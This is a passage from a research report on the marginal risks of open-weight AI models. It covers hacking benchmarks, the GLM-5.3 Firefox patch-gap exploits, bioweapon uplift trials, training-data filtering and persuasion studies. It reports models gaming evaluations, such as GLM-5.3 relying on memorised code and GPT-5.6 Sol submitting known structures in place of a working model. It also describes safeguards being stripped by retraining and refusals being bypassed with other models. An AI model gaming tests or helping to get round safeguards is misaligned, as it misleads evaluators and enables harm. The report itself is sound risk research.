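Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight competitors as dangerous. Its comparison of exploits is still fairly believable because it roughly agrees with ExploitBench, where Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Its comparison of safeguards needs more caution because Anthropic chose the techniques and was judging its own defences. Other testers support its findings on GLM-5.3's safeguards. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it refused none.

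GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Each scenario was an attack with several dependent stages, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate work across several machines and recover from failures. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though the two sets were not identical. GLM-5.3 thus seems closer to the best closed models at writing an exploit than at running a whole operation.

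*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate exercise in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on its memory of the original code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. The model would have no correct version to remember when helping an attacker look for an unknown flaw, so scores on this kind of test may overstate its ability to find such flaws.

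Closed models do this too, so the comparison between them and GLM-5.3 is more reliable than the scores themselves. The same doubt applies to ExploitBench and CyberGym, since both use flaws that were already public.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index in October 2026, but Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research had previously estimated a lag of 5.7 months for the open-weight models it tested on 291 tasks. Epoch AI found a smaller lag in general ability, averaging four months since January 2026.

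| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | About 4 months |
| CAISI, in AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of about 15 hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Several | 291 hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
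| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is probably about whether it has matched Mythos Preview. A lag of four months from August 2026 would put it level with the best closed models of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would put it level with those of January or February, which were considerably weaker. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. After a jump like this, an open-weight model that falls just short of the new level can appear several months further behind than one that just reaches it.

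In the Lyptus figures, the length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

None of these estimates measures how much warning a particular defender had. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A small water utility without access could not search its own systems with the model, although it benefits when its suppliers fix their products and it installs the fixes.

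### The patch-gap experiment

The fullest test of an open-weight model against real software took place in autumn 2026. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how they and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. They studied the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Anyone can read Firefox's code, including fixes that have not yet reached users, and a fix reveals where the flaw is.

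Six versions of Firefox came out between September 17 and October 26, 2026. For each one, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only what an attacker could have known on the day of release, and allowed it up to 48 hours. It compromised all six, the fastest in 12 hours. Each time, it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords, and send them to the attacker. The visitor did not have to click on anything.

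Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, weeks before Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, published the fixes, so the model could not have memorised them. Memorisation is the main reason to doubt results from tests that use old flaws.

The six successes were not fully independent, however. Firefox has several layers of protection, and the flaw that a published fix revealed did not get through all of them, so the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Mozilla repaired this second flaw in the version of October 27 after Ament and colleagues reported it, and they expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

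Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Total spending on the Firefox work exceeded $100,000 because the researchers first had to build a realistic offline copy of the target and test their methods. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers have $100,000 to spend on preparation.

A total of $100,000 for six versions averages about $16,700 each, but the average would fall with more attacks. If $94,000 of the total was preparation, and an attacker then compromised a new version every week for a year, each attack would cost about $2,800, including preparation. Spreading the preparation cost this way is much easier for an organised group that attacks often, or one that sells its tools to others, than for a lone beginner.

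GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, where the researchers also spent around $100,000 on computing. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, as a candidate because early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. GLM-5.3's success in all six attempts against Firefox shows how much the outcome depends on the target, and an average score across many programs can hide such differences.

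The researchers presented their work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. No safeguards from Z.ai or any other company whose service they used interrupted them. A company that runs an open-weight model on its computers can monitor its use, but any monitoring in this case did not stop the work.

Closed models can also exploit the patch gap. Anthropic had shown that Mythos could work backwards from fixes for Microsoft Windows, whose code is not public. Ament and colleagues argue that such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model, and that anyone can now download a model that does most of what they require. This is a clear case of marginal risk, but the experiment did not cover the rest of a crime, such as drawing victims to the page and profiting from what it steals. Software makers can also shrink the patch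 gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, or by releasing them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slower than the 12 to 48 hours GLM-5.3 needed.

### Tests on industrial controllers

Power and water utilities depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Many of these computers are small devices called programmable logic controllers. They are harder to attack than a web browser because outsiders usually can't read their code or watch what happens inside them.

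The security company Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an existing exploit for one controller to work on a similar one. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that water utilities are among the users of such devices. The researchers began with one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and switched to another, Claude Opus 4.6, when they could not get a working exploit.

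The researchers eventually succeeded, but the model needed a lot of help. They had to steer it away from dead ends, correct its mistakes and supply analysis it could not do alone. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of work, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees. After the central problem was solved, the model produced two working variants within 12 minutes. When the researchers asked it to extend the exploit further, it permanently disabled the controller.

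Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the device. The expert therefore gained nothing from AI in this case, and a novice could not have given the model the guidance it needed. Attackers also have easier options. Several well-known attacks used the controllers' normal engineering commands, and attackers recently disrupted American water facilities through controllers exposed to the internet.

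This finding could soon be out of date. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and stronger closed models have followed. By June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks and in CAISI's overall hacking score. An open-weight model may therefore already give the same limited help with controllers, although neither institute's comparison covered work on controllers.

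In a second test, the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that three models produced a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

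Frenos did not name the models, but the three leaders must have been closed, because no open-weight model scored above 36.2%. The best open-weight model beat three other models that the company counted as frontier systems, which succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder thought better tools would have improved the scores. But the models did not have to carry out their plans, and they were given information about the targets that a real attacker would have to collect.

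To cause a chosen kind of physical damage, an attacker must understand the plant as well as control its computers. The same controller may run a pump in one place and a conveyor belt in another. The attacker has to know what it is connected to, how the operators will respond and which separate safety devices might prevent the damage. In earlier research, Forescout showed that an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, but even that took substantial expertise. At the time, the company suggested that defending against such attacks should probably not be a high priority for organisations. It now thinks progress in AI is a reason to reconsider.

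Interrupting a service takes much less knowledge than damaging a plant in a planned way. The controller in Forescout's test was destroyed by accident. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt an essential service. An unskilled attacker with an error-prone model might therefore cut off a town's water without knowing how.

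## Trials and tests of help with biological weapons

Making a biological weapon can involve four stages, and a model that helps with one may not help with another. The first is gathering information about the organism. The second is planning, which covers materials, steps and what to do when a step fails. The third is laboratory work, which takes practical skill as well as knowledge. The fourth is design, which means altering genetic or protein sequences so that they do something natural ones don't. An attacker who uses a known pathogen unaltered can skip this stage. No public experiment covers all four stages, and researchers use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous parts.

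Most tests measure information and planning, because these can be tested with only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on computer-based tasks for up to 13 hours. Those who could use leading models of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those who could not, and on several tests they beat experts. Participants with model access often did worse than the same models working alone, so they probably failed to recognise or use some good answers. The tasks did not test whether participants could act on the answers, as an attacker would need to do.

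### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest public trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

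Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. It is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have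 missed a moderate one.

The secondary results suggest some benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This comparison is less reliable because people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who drop out. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner, and across the four main tasks a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

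After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 1.32 would add about two successes for every hundred novices.

Both the group with access to AI models and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the group with access, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. That group's confidence in the models fell during the study, while people in the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

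The trial left out some of what a real attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set anything up. They did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and could study at home, which the rules forbade. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

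Hong and colleagues tested only closed models, but without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The result is therefore a fair guide to how much an open-weight model of the same ability would have helped novices in mid-2025. Because the comparison group had the internet, the result also comes close to measuring marginal risk over published information.

### Whether newer models would help more

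The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Developers release new models much faster than that, so the results of such trials will always be about older ones. The evidence on 2026 models comes from computer tests and a second analysis of the 2025 data.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the research organisation RAND went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focused on choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with access to models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

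But many of the 56 had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method to join the pieces. Only 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The rate for an average novice could be lower, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the best at lab work.

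The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find a larger effect, but how much larger is unclear, because a novice could get correct answers to the old questions and still fail to finish the work.

SecureBio staff also doubt that would-be attackers' inexperience will protect the public for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard, but fewer than one in fourteen completed all three central tasks.

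Automation could make manual skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn typed requests into experiments. People built and stocked the laboratory and repaired some faults, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Experts consulted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) found that automated laboratories for hire can run particular procedures but not the range of tasks a human researcher can. For now, a novice with a good plan has to carry out most of it by hand.

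Even a clear result in a new trial would be hard to convert into an estimate of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in such a trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much a capable attacker could gain by retraining the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and retrained the model with the company's own methods. The retrained model almost never refused a request and scored higher on several biology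 tests.

Four tests of practical knowledge, planning and troubleshooting compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. On one test, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, and on the other three it scored lower. On a further set of tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

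OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level, even after the hostile retraining.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models in the same way. The comparison with o3 was more favorable to gpt-oss, because o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model and the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The tests also covered only information and planning, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. Even so, the method was stricter than the usual practice of checking how often the unmodified model refuses,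 which shows almost nothing about what a determined user could do with the weights.

Later developers have compared their own models with gpt-oss. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its open-weight Code World Model scored at or below gpt-oss, a Qwen model and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick on biology and chemistry tests. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. This is a reasonable judgement about one release, but it also illustrates the rising baseline, since gpt-oss itself may have added slightly to the help people could already get.

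### Keeping dangerous material out of training data

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the main safeguard that can still work after a model's weights are released. Attempts to erase knowledge after training have proved much easier to reverse.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, they first removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, using a keyword search and, in one version, a small AI model that checked the documents the search had flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, and in one format they did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

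The gap survived further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as other safeguards had withstood. But that is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. Some attackers would lack the text or the skill to use it. Filtering can therefore stop casual users, but it would barely delay the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has millions of dollars to spend.

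When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models still answered questions about it well. The researchers note that a person with a search tool could read the same passage without a model, so the added help may be limited. A novice who can't understand the passage might still benefit from a model's explanation. Another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

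Weak filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without that reduction. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for niche topics or simple tendencies such as offensive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Finding every dangerous document is also hard in datasets as large as those used to train leading models.

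In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to become worse at predicting such text. Bringing this one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same held for dangerous biology in much larger models, retraining would become a significant expense, but their model was far smaller than any that worries governments.

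### Biological design models

Some AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or to design new molecules. Because these models help with design, while chatbots mostly help with information and planning, they matter more to people who could make and test the designs. Developers usually release their weights openly, and the models are small enough for many university groups to run and modify.

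Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard here as well. The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large sets of viral data. To measure the effect of filtering, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the data. The filtered models made worse predictions about viral proteins and almost equally good ones about other proteins. The drop in performance on viral proteins grew with model size. But most of the drop was in a single family of viruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

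Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, the computing cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models somewhat better. Evo 2 may not even need retraining. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how researchers used the model's internal data to recover some of the ability that filtering should have prevented.

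A developer can also keep a design model closed and decide who may use it, but general-purpose AI agents may weaken that protection. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T) could rebuild published biological tools. Each model had the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and either the full paper or only its summary.

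All four models roughly matched the simplest tool, a molecular design program whose developer has never published its code. On a second tool, which designs proteins, the models' best attempts reached 112.5% of the original's result for Opus 5, 97.7% for Kimi K3, 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82.4% for Qwen. None clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to, but it had submitted a list of known structures instead of a working model. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average.

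The scores covered one function of each tool, and the two public tools may have been in the models' training data. This is less of a concern for the unpublished program, although the models may have read the paper about it. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused the task, but an attacker could use Kimi K3 instead, so an open-weight agent can undermine restrictions on a closed model.

Agents can also operate existing tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can now do some design work with little supervision, which gives non-experts access to methods they could not have used alone. Experts can use agents to try many more designs than before. In both cases the product is a sequence in a file, which someone still has to make and test.

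### Biological thresholds for closed models

Several developers of closed models have set thresholds of biological ability at which they add safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make biological weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability. Google DeepMind also strengthened its safeguards that year, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The three companies described better security, tighter controls on use and real-time monitoring.

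These decisions were precautions, taken because tests could not show that the models were safe. The laboratory trial gives partial evidence on whether they were needed, since its participants used Claude Opus 4 without filters and got at most modest help. The precautions may still have been justified, because the trial could have missed a moderate effect and included only novices.

Anthropic's later admission about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned a higher threshold, which covers help for state programmes with moderate resources. Zhang quotes the company's warning that showing a model has not reached that threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current tests. A developer can respond to such doubt by adding safeguards to a closed model after release, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published.

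In one common kind of test, skilled attackers get past a closed model's safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts, although each failure may alert the company. Developers of closed models can also limit dangerous knowledge to users they have checked, such as vaccine researchers. These protections are lost when a model with the same ability is open-weight. The remaining protections are any filtering of the training data and measures outside the model, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.

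Open-weight models have probably already reached the level of ability that led to the precautions of 2025. The retrained gpt-oss came close to o3 in August 2025. Open-weight models have lagged only a short time behind closed ones since then, so the best of them in late 2026 should be well ahead of Claude Opus 4, unless their developers filtered much of the biology out of the training data. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that 2026 models give better advice, novices can now get some of it from a model that nobody monitors.

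### Trained teams and states

A trial of novices mainly measures whether AI can make up for missing skills. A trained team already has those skills, so it can ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants struggled with both. Experts may therefore get more from the same model, and the small effect on novices is not an upper limit on the effect for experts.

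The little evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among 50 experts and by 0.25 among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer effect. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with models and 0.37 with only the internet, though reviewers considered none of the plans fully workable. Neither result shows whether a model would make an experienced team faster or more successful in the laboratory.

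States already have specialists and laboratories, so a chatbot may add little. A state weapons programme would be more likely to gain from design models, or from agents that let a small staff test many more ideas. It could also train an open-weight model on its own secret laboratory results. OpenAI's simulation of an attacker is the closest public test of this, but it used no such secret data and involved no laboratory work.

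## Experiments on political persuasion

A model used to influence an election has to change people's minds, whereas tests of hacking measure whether it can complete a task. Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation with the model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at AISI and several universities published the largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025.

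In a study run between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, some open-weight and some closed. The study reports 76,977 participants over three rounds, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

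The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so an effect of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

### What made the models persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

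Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. The effect was 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 when they were told to argue with facts and evidence. Telling stories worked no better than the basic instruction, and appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, much less than public concern about targeted political messages would suggest.

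The most persuasive models made the largest number of checkable claims, and those claims were less often true. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They estimated that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

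The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told an open-weight Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### A small open-weight model against closed ones

The most important result for comparing open-weight and closed models concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers had it write at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the one most likely to persuade. The table shows the effects in points, with and without this selection.

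| Model | Kind | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Closed | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | Closed | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Closed | 11.8 | 12.7 |

With selection, the small model was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o and roughly three quarters as persuasive as the newer version. The open-weight and closed figures come from different rounds of the study, so differences of a few tenths of a point between them are not meaningful.

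In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg said that fine-tuning could make even tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as the largest closed ones. This slightly overstates the results. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. Nearly all of the gain came from a second model, which was a version of the closed GPT-4o.

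Someone who wanted to avoid closed models entirely would have to train an open-weight model to pick the replies. The study did not test this, but it should be possible, since the best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o. Collecting the conversations may be harder. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which a state or a well-funded campaign could afford but most individuals could not. AISI does not let researchers share the transcripts of these later experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

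A larger open-weight model may not need any of this. In the first round of the *Science* study, Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B each had an effect of 8.7 points after ordinary chat training, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o.

### Why the capability lag matters less for elections

If a model is three quarters as persuasive as another, its user can make up the difference by having it talk to more people. In hacking, by contrast, a slightly worse model can fail completely, as GLM-5.2 did when it stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack.

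The lag is also less useful to defenders here than in cybersecurity. Software companies can use those months to find and repair flaws, but there is no equivalent repair for voters' opinions. Social media platforms could use the time to improve their detection of fake accounts, though they would need to do so whichever model the accounts used.

Smaller models also know less, but this may not make them much less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. A campaign that does not care about the truth therefore loses little by using a model that often gets its facts wrong.

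The closed models in these experiments also argued for political positions when asked, which legitimate campaigns might want them to do. The marginal risk of an open-weight release is therefore smaller than the persuasive effect itself. The release frees users from monitoring and from the developer's decisions about which positions its model will argue for.

These comparisons involve models from 2024 and early 2025, and the closed models' lead could have grown since. Some evidence suggests it has not grown dramatically. The closed models that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested up to May 2026 had an effect of about 13 or 14 points, not far above GPT-4o's 11.8 in spring 2025. The issues and control groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no jump like the one in hacking ability in April 2026.

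### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. In December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that tested how chatbots affected voters before three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned each of 2,306 American citizens to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters*.

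*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters, a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*.

The effects in the other two countries, Canada and Poland, were much larger, averaging about ten points. More than 1,500 Canadians took part in the week before the federal election of April 2025, and more than 2,100 Poles took part in the two weeks before the presidential election that May. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the Canadian effect fell by more than half when the chatbot could not use facts and data. This agrees with the British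 finding that models persuade mainly by supplying information.

Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in a further experiment with 500 people, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as an American test on a specific issue. Opinions of Trump and Harris moved least, probably because most Americans already had firm views of them. If so, referendums and contests between little-known candidates are more vulnerable to this kind of persuasion than presidential elections.

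The chatbots were instructed to stick to facts but did not always do so. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots' claims were less accurate when supporting right-wing positions. A campaign using such chatbots could therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

### Ordinary adverts and written messages

The American effect was roughly four times that of traditional political adverts in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, which implies that an advert had an effect of about one point. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and *Science* studies, told *Scientific American* that a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than video adverts usually achieve. However, an advert takes much less of a voter's time than a six-minute conversation and can reach millions of people who never agreed to discuss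 politics.

In the British study, GPT-4o was also more persuasive in conversation at first, moving people 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 points for a single 200-word message. A month later, the effects were nearly equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small difference.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report American experiments in which neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message, even at the start. The British study was much larger and so better able to detect a difference, but its one-month results suggest that the disagreement may not matter much in practice, because a campaign that sends everyone the same short message could have nearly as much lasting effect per person.

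### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI persuades better than the people campaigns already employ, a question the *Science* and *Nature* studies left open. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the closed models shifted them by 4.6 points more than that. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted views by 6.9 points, and the models exceeded this by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Claude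 Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The experiment also slowed the debaters by preventing them from pasting in prepared text. Workers in a real influence operation could paste text, so the gap between them and a model may be smaller than the experiment suggests.

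Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to change a vote in November. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

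### From a paid chat to a vote

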